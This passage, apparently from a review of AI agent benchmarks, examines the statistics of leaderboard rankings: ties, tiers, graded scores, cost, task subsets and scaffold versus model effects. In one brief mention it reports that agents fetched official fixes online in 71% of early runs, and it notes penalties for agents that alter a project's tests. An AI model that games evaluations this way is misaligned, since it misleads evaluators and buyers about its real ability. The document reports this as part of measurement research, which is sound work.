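Huang applied the procedure to the 134 submissions on SWE-bench's own board. The 12 projects contribute very different numbers of tasks, so Huang tried giving each project equal weight. The scaffold Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been tied for first place with one other submission, fell from 0.792 to 0.768. The scaffold TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell only from 0.788 to 0.780 and took the lead. The largest change in any submission's score was 12 points.

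Neither order has much support, though. The top ten submissions form 45 pairs. Under the equal weighting, 5 pairs had a stable winner, 1 depended on the mix, and 39 were unresolved because the interval included zero or the gap was under 2 points. Even the five stable results are doubtful, because at a 5% error rate, 45 comparisons of equally good agents would produce about two false winners on average. When Huang widened the intervals to account for testing all 45 pairs, no pair had a clear winner.

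Equal weighting also makes the scores less precise. The interval for Live-SWE-agent's reweighted score runs from 0.690 to 0.833, about twice as wide as one would expect for its ordinary pass rate, partly because a few tasks from a small project now account for a twelfth of the total. Hardly anyone divides their work evenly among these 12 projects, either. The new order is therefore no more correct than the old one, but it shows how easily a reasonable change in the mix of tasks can rearrange entries this close together.

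Reweighting matters less on some other boards. On tau2-bench, giving the airline, retail and telecom tasks equal weight moved no score by more than 2.2 points, but all six pairs of agents that Huang could compare were unresolved anyway. On DataAgentBench, which tests agents on answering questions from databases, some scores moved by up to 9.2 points, but the leader stayed first. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, Claude Opus 5 completes 459 of 555 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completes 455. Weighting the benchmark's nine domains equally would put Sonnet ahead, 87.15% to 86.68%.

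### Statistical ties and tiers

When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can separate them. Let *b* be the number that only the first agent solves and *c* the number that only the second solves. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test gives the chance that fair coins would land at least as unevenly. As a rule of thumb, the lead is significant at the usual 5% level if

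|*b* − *c*| > 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*).

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies an exact version of this test to the top thirty entries of SWE-bench Verified. Neighboring entries typically had different results on 61 tasks, so one would have needed a lead of more than 15 tasks to pass the test. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighboring pairs passed.

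The leading systems are hard to tell apart because they succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. All of the top ten solve 285 of the 500 tasks and none of them solves another 51, so only 164 tasks distinguish any of them. Dropping uninformative tasks would make the gaps look larger but no more certain, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish at least some of the top twenty, the spread between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair was separable. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of neighbors near the top whose scores differ would take about 26,000 tasks.

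Many agent benchmarks are far smaller than SWE-bench Verified. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) calculate the smallest gap between two agents that a benchmark of *n* tasks can resolve. Even if one agent wins every task on which the two disagree, it needs at least six such wins to meet the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the agents were equally good, one or the other would win all of five disagreements 6.25% of the time, and all of six 3.1% of the time. The smallest resolvable gap is therefore 6/*n*, which is 1.2 points with 500 tasks but 12.5 points with the 48 SWE-bench tasks that they could compare across runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). For AssistantBench, which had 33 usable tasks, it is 18.2 points. The best and worst AssistantBench runs are 15.2 points apart, so no two runs can be separated.

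A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee a clear order either. MMLU-Pro, a question-answering test for language models, has 12,032 questions, yet *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found four of the nine neighboring pairs in its top ten unresolved. Much depends on how widely the entrants' scores vary. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, 24 entries scored from 0.2% to 52.6%, and Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of the 23 neighboring pairs.

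If neighboring agents are tied, a leaderboard can list tiers instead of ranks. Dong and colleagues build the tiers from the top of the ranking down. The first agent leads the first tier, and each agent below joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it leads a new tier. To decide what is significant, they shuffle the agents' names within each task many times and record how large the differences between agents become by chance. They test all pairs together so that the chance of any false split stays at about 5%.

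In results from September 1, 2026, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified formed a single tier, as did the top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The top ten on OSWorld-Verified, the current version of the desktop benchmark, formed two. No neighboring pair differed significantly on any of the three leaderboards. SWE-bench Verified separated its leaders better in September 2024, when its top ten spanned 19.2 points and three tiers, compared with 3.6 points and one tier in September 2026.

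A weak test would also produce ties, so Dong and colleagues checked what theirs could detect. On SWE-bench Verified, it finds a true difference of about 6.3 points 80% of the time, and it sorted ten real entries spaced 5.7 points apart into ten separate tiers. The largest gap between neighbors in the current top ten is 1.4 points. Nor have these agents run out of unsolved tasks, because even together they solve only 91%. (The submissions on SWE-bench's own board are older and weaker than the leaders of Vals AI's table.)

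The number of tiers is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues drew new random samples from the 500 tasks, with repeats allowed, the SWE-bench top ten formed two tiers in 59% of them. The number also depends on the statistical rule. Liu and colleagues found three tiers in the top thirty without correcting for the number of tests, and two after correcting. And a tie doesn't prove that two agents are equally good. Among the SWE-bench runs that Srinivasan and Menzies compared, 40.1% of pairs were unresolved, but they could be reasonably confident that the true difference was within 10 points for only 4.8%.

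Some hidden tests accept wrong repairs, which adds to the uncertainty. Another research group had rechecked the top thirty agents' accepted repairs with stronger tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's repairs and between 10.8% and 23.2% across agents. Applying these corrections made the leading group clearer by shrinking the top tier from 23 agents to five. The order of neighboring agents remained uncertain. The corrections reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had different scores, but deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random reversed about as many, usually between 4 and 11. The original order of those neighbors was mostly noise, so nearly any change of that size would have rearranged it.

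An agent at the bottom of one tier may be closer to the leader of the tier below than to the leader of its own. Rank intervals avoid these hard boundaries. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) count how many others are significantly better than each entrant and how many are significantly worse. If 4 of 30 entrants are better and 10 are worse, the entrant's rank could be anywhere from 5th to 20th. The method also gives a second, usually wider interval for the rank on a new kind of task, provided the new kind resembles the old ones. A buyer usually needs this second interval. In the researchers' simulations with some truly tied entrants, their method captured the true ranks 98% of the time, while resampling the data and recording how the ranks vary did so only 66% of the time.

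### Pass/fail and graded scores

A benchmark that can no longer separate the best systems is saturated, and is usually replaced with a harder one. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, for flagships from seven companies. In a typical card, only a third of the agent results were comparable with the previous flagship's, meaning that both used the same benchmark version, subset and scaffold. The last of these cards to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the top ten systems on its leaderboard still failed 20% to 24% of the tasks. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of flawed tests and contamination, so saturation can't fully explain why benchmarks are abandoned. Rapid turnover makes it hard to follow progress from one model to the next.

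Dong and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring causes much of the saturation. Their best example is ALE-Bench, the set of 40 programming contests mentioned earlier. Its official score is a contest rating, which separates the top ten models into three tiers (or at least two, since 40 tasks leave some doubt about the third). The researchers rescored the same runs pass/fail, as most agent benchmarks would, and passed any run that at least matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the three tiers became one. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and pass/fail scoring gave no credit for the margin.

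A score threshold separates only agents whose ability is near it, so raising it to separate stronger agents can leave weaker ones tied. With the contest winner's score as the threshold, ALE-Bench separated the top ten models released after 2025 into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest. With a threshold chosen to separate the earlier models, the later top ten were tied.

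The researchers propose a graded score for tasks that produce a measurable quantity, such as a program's speed. Let *J* be the agent's result, *J*₀ a baseline and *J*₁ a reference such as an expert's result. A run that fails the basic validity check scores 0. Otherwise

score = log(*J* / *J*₀) / log(*J*₁ / *J*₀), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3.

Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast. An agent that also doubles the speed scores 1, one that quadruples it scores 2, and one that makes the program at least eight times as fast scores 3, the maximum. The logarithm follows from two requirements, that the score must not depend on the unit of measurement and that successive improvements must add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. The maximum keeps a single task on which the expert gained little speed from dominating the average. Without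 it, a task on which the expert gained only 0.1% would make up a third of the total score on SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of speeding up real software.

The graded score separates agents better on only some benchmarks. The table shows how many tiers the top ten fall into under each scoring rule (SWE-fficiency has only seven models). AlgoTune tests agents on speeding up numerical programs, and MLE-bench tests them on machine-learning competitions. The last row covers a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

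| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, official score | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | same as pass/fail | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | same as pass/fail | 3 | not available |

Allowing scores above the reference does little to separate agents if few runs beat it, and on MLE-bench a few extreme results made the ranking less clear. SWE-fficiency's official score was already graded rather than pass-or-fail, but it still put all the agents in one tier because its averaging method lets failed tasks dominate the result.

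A bigger limitation is that many tasks have nothing to measure beyond pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found a measurable quantity in 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and the test times the new query, compares the time with a threshold and then discards it. Samples of 20 to 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and tau2-bench contained no such tasks. In a small re-run of 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, pass/fail scoring tied three of four models. On one of these, a portfolio-optimization task, every run by the three tied models passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold and the other two's was 1.3-fold. Across all 13 tasks, however, graded scoring separated only one pair of the tied models, and only narrowly. More scoring tiers are also not always better, because further speedups don't matter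 once a query is fast enough for its users.

A benchmark can give partial credit for work that has no single measurable quantity. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 software changes from the freelancing company Toptal. The engineer who wrote each task also split it into weighted criteria. Failing an essential criterion caps the score, and some violations, such as altering the project's own tests, reduce it to zero. The researchers ran seven models five times on each task and found four tiers. The lowest four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so pass/fail scoring would have placed them close together near zero. With partial credit they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

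Partial credit changes what the score estimates. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned full credit in 3.0% of its runs and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max in 1.0%, but Qwen's average with partial credit was slightly higher, 33.5% against 32.5%. The data aren't precise enough to show which of the two averages is really higher. Still, a team that can only use finished changes could reasonably prefer a different score from a team whose engineers will complete the agent's work. Partial credit also didn't clearly separate the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. The choice of tasks contributed two to ten times as much uncertainty as variation between runs, so a clearer order would require more tasks, and running the same ones again would hardly help.

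### Cost as a separate measure

When a score ignores cost, agents can raise it by spending more. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made this argument in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They compared three elaborate agents from published papers with simple strategies. One strategy, called warming, asked GPT-4 for a program, ran the example tests that came with the problem, and tried again up to five times if the program failed, with slightly more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.

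The researchers concluded that accuracy alone can't identify progress in agent design, because anyone can raise it by retrying. Retrying is unusually effective on HumanEval because the agent can check its answers against example tests. The researchers allowed that elaborate designs might still prove useful on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. They added that scientists comparing ways of building models may want to leave out dollar prices, which change for commercial reasons, but that buyers need those prices and can be misled by a stand-in such as model size.

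Large cost differences among tied agents are still common. Dong and colleagues compared token use for the six agents in Terminal-Bench 2.0's top tier that have logs of it, and found that the highest median per run was 7.3 times the lowest. For the four with list prices, the median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of these used the model with the highest price per token, so a model's price per token is a poor guide to what a run will cost. On *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 464 tasks at an estimated $16, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 459 at an estimated $191. These estimates use an introductory price for Gemini and leave out the discounts providers give for text a model has already processed, so the real cost ratio may differ.

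One way to combine the two measures is to put a price on success. Huang does this for four systems on tau2-bench with the formula

utility = success rate − λ × cost per run in dollars,

where λ is the amount of success a buyer would give up to save a dollar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first as long as λ is below 0.0514, and OpenAI's o4-mini comes first at higher values. Since 1/0.0514 is about 19.5, Claude is the better choice for a buyer to whom one more completed task is worth over $19.50, and o4-mini is better for anyone who values it less. These are best estimates, and the success rates behind them were among the unresolved comparisons. But the example shows why no leaderboard can choose one correct price on everyone's behalf. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately for the same reason. When they blended cost into the ALE-Bench score, the result mostly ranked the models by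 cheapness.

HAL instead uses the Pareto frontier. A buyer starts with the cheapest system on it and decides at each step up whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra money. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the extra accuracy was not statistically supported in 27 of 35 steps on seven benchmarks. They recalculated costs from HAL's token logs at uniform prices, because some published costs were wrong or out of date. On SWE-bench, the most accurate run cost $170.78. A run costing $34.16 was 14.6 points less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant on 48 tasks. Since 14.6 points is still the best estimate of the difference, it would be a mistake to treat the two as equal. A sensible buyer would test both on more tasks before paying five times as much.

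### Why a smaller set of tasks can preserve the broad order

Even with so many ties, a benchmark can lose half its tasks and still mostly preserve its ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven HAL benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds in all. The method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Ndzomga chose these tasks using some agents' results, then checked how well the tasks ranked other agents.

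On the seven benchmarks with enough such tasks, the filter removed 63% of all tasks. Ndzomga measured agreement with the full ranking by Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one. The average ρ was 0.95 for newly submitted agents and 0.93 for agents whose scaffold was not used to choose the tasks. Random subsets of the same size did nearly as well on some benchmarks, but an unlucky draw could lower ρ to as little as 0.54 on Online Mind2Web.

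Medium-difficulty tasks work well because agents' results differ most on them. If a share *p* of agents solve a task, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when half of them solve it and under 0.05 when 95% do. Tasks that almost all agents fail are equally uninformative, and a set of only the hardest tasks gave an average ρ of just 0.64.

Absolute scores were much harder to predict than rankings. Ndzomga measured their accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, R² fell from 0.90 when predicting one agent from all the others to 0.65 when predicting agents on an unfamiliar scaffold. The rank correlation ρ fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. If a new scaffold raised every model's score by 10 points, predictions based on older scaffolds would all be 10 points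 too low but would still rank the models correctly.

This finding is possible even if the tasks can't reliably order agents with neighboring ranks, because ρ measures agreement across the whole ranking. If 30 agents fell into five clearly separated tiers of six, and we shuffled the order within each tier at random, the new ranking would have an average ρ of 0.96 with the original. Kendall's τ, a stricter measure based on how many pairs stay in the same order, would average 0.83. Ndzomga's best values were between 0.90 and 0.96 for ρ and between 0.80 and 0.87 for τ. We would therefore expect agreement at that level from tasks that identified the tiers but gave no information about the order within them.

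Liu and colleagues found the same contrast within SWE-bench Verified. They used KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that is close to 1 when a test's items consistently separate strong candidates from weak ones. KR-20 was 0.994 for all 134 submissions but 0.475 for the top ten. The same 500 tasks can therefore reliably separate strong agents from mediocre ones without reliably ranking the best ones.

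Ndzomga's agreement figures are also biased upward because the small ranking and the full ranking use the same runs. An agent that was lucky on a medium-difficulty task was lucky in both. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports similar agreement for random subsets of 15 tasks from each of HAL's benchmarks. The average ρ with the full ranking was 0.932, at an estimated saving of 82%. The paper notes that such agreement shows that the subset retains the information in the full ranking, but not that the full ranking is valid.

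The filter also has practical limits. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range, too few to use. Medium-difficulty tasks can also become easy when models suddenly improve, so Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark. Buyers who want to estimate costs need a separate sample, because the hardest tasks are also the most expensive. In the SWE-bench runs that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, attempts at tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved cost $4.38 each on average, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. A sample of only medium-difficulty tasks underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

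## Whether a rank belongs to the model or to its scaffold

Each row of an agent leaderboard describes a model together with its scaffold, the software around it. Many readers want to know which model is best, but the answer can change with the scaffold, even when the ranking stays the same across different tasks.

Snorkel AI, a data company, lists several models with two scaffolds each on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the command-line benchmark. With Terminus 2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 73.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scores 66.1%. With each company's own scaffold, Gemini scores 65.8% and Claude 68.9%. Gemini leads by 7.8 points with Terminus 2 and trails by 3.1 with the companies' scaffolds, but each score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the 3.1-point gap may not be real. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scores almost the same with both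 scaffolds (65.6% and 65.8%).

Many leaderboards don't record enough to show whether a rank belongs to the model or to its scaffold. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of the 134 submissions on SWE-bench's own Verified leaderboard name a single model in a usable form. Some entries give a web address instead, and others spell the same model's name differently.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and several colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a method for working out how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each part of the measurement. Suppose several examiners grade essays by the same pupils on several topics. A strict examiner who grades every pupil lowers all the grades equally, so the pupils' order stays the same. But an examiner who likes one pupil's style can change the order. An effect specific to one pupil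 with one examiner is called an interaction.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues, in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to agents. Models take the place of pupils, tasks the place of topics, and scaffolds the place of examiners. If *p* is the chance that a run succeeds, they treat its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as a sum of separate effects:

| Effect | Example | Can it change the order of models tested under the same conditions? |
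|---|---|---|
| Model | One model does better across tasks and scaffolds | Yes, and this is what the test should detect |
| Task | A task is hard for everyone | No |
| Scaffold | A scaffold helps every model equally | No |
| Scaffold–task | A scaffold's search tool makes one task easier for every model | No |
| Model–task | A model happens to know one programming library well | Yes |
| Model–scaffold | A model often makes mistakes in one scaffold's command format | Yes |
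| Residual | A single run goes well or badly by luck | Yes |

Which of these effects count as noise depends on whether the claim is about the model or the whole system. A company buying a finished coding assistant benefits from a good match between the model and its scaffold. That match is noise to a company looking for the best model to put into its own scaffold.

Suppose every model attempts *t* tasks with each of *s* scaffolds. Let *V*_M be the variance of the model effects, *V*_MS and *V*_MT the variances of the model–scaffold and model–task interactions, and *V*_R the residual variance. The reliability of the ranking of models is then

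reliability = *V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_MS/*s* + *V*_MT/*t* + *V*_R/(*s* × *t*)).

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and the true ones. More tasks shrink the two terms that contain *t*, but a model that happens to suit the chosen scaffolds keeps that advantage on every new task. As the number of tasks grows without limit, reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

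ceiling = *V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_MS/*s*).

For example, let *V*_M, *V*_MS and *V*_MT all be 1 and let *V*_R be 3.29, which is π²/3, the standard residual variance for pass/fail results on the log-odds scale. With two scaffolds and 50 tasks,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/50 + 3.29/100) = 0.64.

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.66 |
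| 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.78 |

Doubling the number of scaffolds here raises reliability to 0.78, while doubling the number of tasks takes just as many runs and barely helps. Even spreading the original 100 runs over four scaffolds gives 0.76. If the effects follow normal distributions, a reliability of 0.64 means that two randomly chosen models are ranked in the right order about 80% of the time.

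For a ranking of whole systems, the scaffold effects and the model–scaffold interactions are part of the signal. If *V*_S and *V*_ST are the variances of the scaffold effects and the scaffold–task interactions,

system reliability = (*V*_M + *V*_S + *V*_MS) / (*V*_M + *V*_S + *V*_MS + (*V*_MT + *V*_ST + *V*_R)/*t*).

If *V*_S and *V*_ST are also 1, then 50 tasks give 3 / (3 + 5.29/50) = 0.97. The same results can therefore rank systems very reliably but models only moderately well.

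Reliability also depends on how similar the models are. If *V*_M were 0.25 instead of 1 in the example with two scaffolds and 50 tasks, the reliability of the model ranking would drop from 0.64 to 0.31, even with the same tasks and scaffolds.

### How reliably HAL ranks systems and models

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from HAL's results. They counted a model at two reasoning-effort settings as two models.

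| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Ceiling for models with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
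| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

These figures imply that Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing test, ranks a random pair of systems correctly about 95% of the time but a random pair of models only about 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The benchmark has 300 tasks, and unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of its model ranking by only 0.005. Of the nine benchmarks, TAU-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, about 0.10.

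The researchers also estimated how closely two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would agree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research results using the original code. The two intervals don't overlap, so the scaffold probably matters more on some benchmarks than on others. But the Online Mind2Web interval is so wide that agreement there could be almost nil or fairly good.

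The intervals are wide because there is little data on scaffolds. HAL used two or three scaffolds on each benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, has 13 models but only 14 model–scaffold combinations, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. The TAU-bench data still include a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had withdrawn because its built-in examples contained benchmark tasks. HAL's records also contain runs that no grader scored, which may distort the estimates further. Systems are much easier to rank than models on all nine benchmarks, but the exact figure for any one benchmark deserves little confidence.

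A ranking of models on agent tasks in general has one more source of noise, because a model may happen to suit a particular benchmark. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks averages out these advantages. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their pooled estimates of the variances are roughly 0.61 for models, 0.13 for model–scaffold interactions, 0.27 for model–benchmark interactions and 0.30 for interactions of all three. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks from one benchmark, reliability would be

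0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + 0.27 + 0.30) = 0.47.

With nine benchmarks, the last two variances shrink to a ninth, and the result is

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57/9) = 0.76.

The projections are slightly lower because real benchmarks have a limited number of tasks. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would still give a projected reliability of 0.71 and would cost $8,144 instead of over $47,000. The researchers found the same benefit from pooling in the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks, on which nine models ran with four scaffolds.

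To check their estimated model effects, the researchers compared them with rankings on four other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the full SWE-bench Verified. They first removed HAL's own versions of any benchmark that overlapped. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.789 for the estimated effects and 0.463 for plain average scores on HAL. The estimated effects agreed better with all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the differences was statistically conclusive.

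### Changing the scaffold and repeating the runs

Scaffold developers often advertise large gains, and some controlled tests seem to support them. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite one study in which five scaffolds differed by up to 27.4 points with the same model, and another in which six differed by up to 23.8. But they note that one of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so much of the difference may come from how well the researchers connected each scaffold. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a comparison of five scaffolds with the model Kimi K3. Several started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused import errors and repeated retries.

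Most of these comparisons also gave each system only one attempt at each task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that single-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the variation between repeated runs. They tested seven models with the coding scaffolds Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many evaluations unchanged. They blocked internet access after discovering that agents had fetched the official fix in 71% of early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. All seven models attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a programmer over an hour, and four also attempted 447 easier tasks.

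Repeating an evaluation changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Overall pass rates changed less, because gains and losses mostly canceled out. The overlap between the files that agents edited in two runs followed the same pattern. It was 0.80 after a repeat, 0.79 after a switch of scaffold and 0.74 after a switch of model, where 1 means that both runs edited exactly the same files.

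No scaffold was consistently best. These are the pass rates on the larger set, averaged where there was more than one attempt per task:

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 70.9% | 66.6% |

Across the four models, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. In eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds on a single model, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. DeepSeek's results show that a single evaluation can mislead. In the first evaluation, all three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference.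 When the two evaluations were combined, the difference fell to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

A few differences were too large to dismiss. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. When a response hits that limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. With OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and all but one failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, which fits this explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076). But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

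The scaffold often had more effect on cost than on the number of tasks solved. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved hard task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode, but there was no detectable difference in the number solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The lightest scaffold isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task against Claude Code's 104, and it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

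### Whether the two studies disagree

Liu and Han's results conflict less than they seem to with the low reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for models, because the two studies mostly address different questions. Liu and Han asked whether changing the scaffold raises or lowers a model's score by more than chance. Hardy and colleagues asked whether the order of the models would stay the same with other scaffolds. Their formula for models leaves out a scaffold's average effect, so three scaffolds could be equally good on average and still produce different rankings of the models. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B and good results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are the kind of model–scaffold interaction that would change the rankings.

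In Liu and Han's data, these interactions change the ranks only of models with similar scores. The four models in the table rank in the same order with all three scaffolds, because about 25 points separate the best from the worst. On the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B last with every scaffold, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second of seven with OpenCode and fourth with mini-SWE-agent.

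The scaffolds in HAL also differ more from one another than the three Liu and Han compared, which were all coding scaffolds that let the model use a command line. HAL mostly compares a general-purpose scaffold with one specialized for the benchmark, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the specialized one did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. On Online Mind2Web, where the estimated agreement between scaffolds is lowest, one scaffold automates a browser and the other works from screenshots. Claude models did better with the browser automation and OpenAI models with the screenshots, so each scaffold favored one company's models.

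The studies conflict on how much the scaffold affects which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, once average differences are set aside. Liu and Han looked for tasks that one scaffold reliably solves and another doesn't, and found no more than chance would produce. Of the 12 tasks on which two scaffolds got different results in both evaluations, the same scaffold won both times on 5. In the same comparison between two models, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that HAL's scaffolds are more varied.

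For coding agents with well-developed scaffolds, Liu and Han's test is the better guide, because it is newer and includes repeats. A 15-point lead on such a leaderboard probably comes from the model, but a 3-point lead could come from the scaffold or from chance. Even a large lead needs checking with a second scaffold if the tasks involve web browsing or the model was trained to work with a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained this way lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another scaffold.

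### Reasoning effort and run modes

A model's settings can also affect its score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort for four models across HAL's benchmarks. Accuracy stayed the same or fell with higher effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. Their abstract calls this a reduction in most runs, but the 21 include ties. Some of the benchmarks are so small that chance could easily decide a comparison, and if effort made no difference, we would expect about half of the comparisons to show no improvement. The result is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it lowers accuracy. For Anthropic's models, "high" effort meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to settings that allow much more.

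The effect of reasoning can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard tasks dropped by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points with Claude Code and 3.4 with OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, the two small gains may be due to chance. Epoch AI notes that some scaffolds on Terminal-Bench set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves, in ways evaluators can't control or even see. Two leaderboard rows for the same model may therefore differ in reasoning effort as well as in scaffold.

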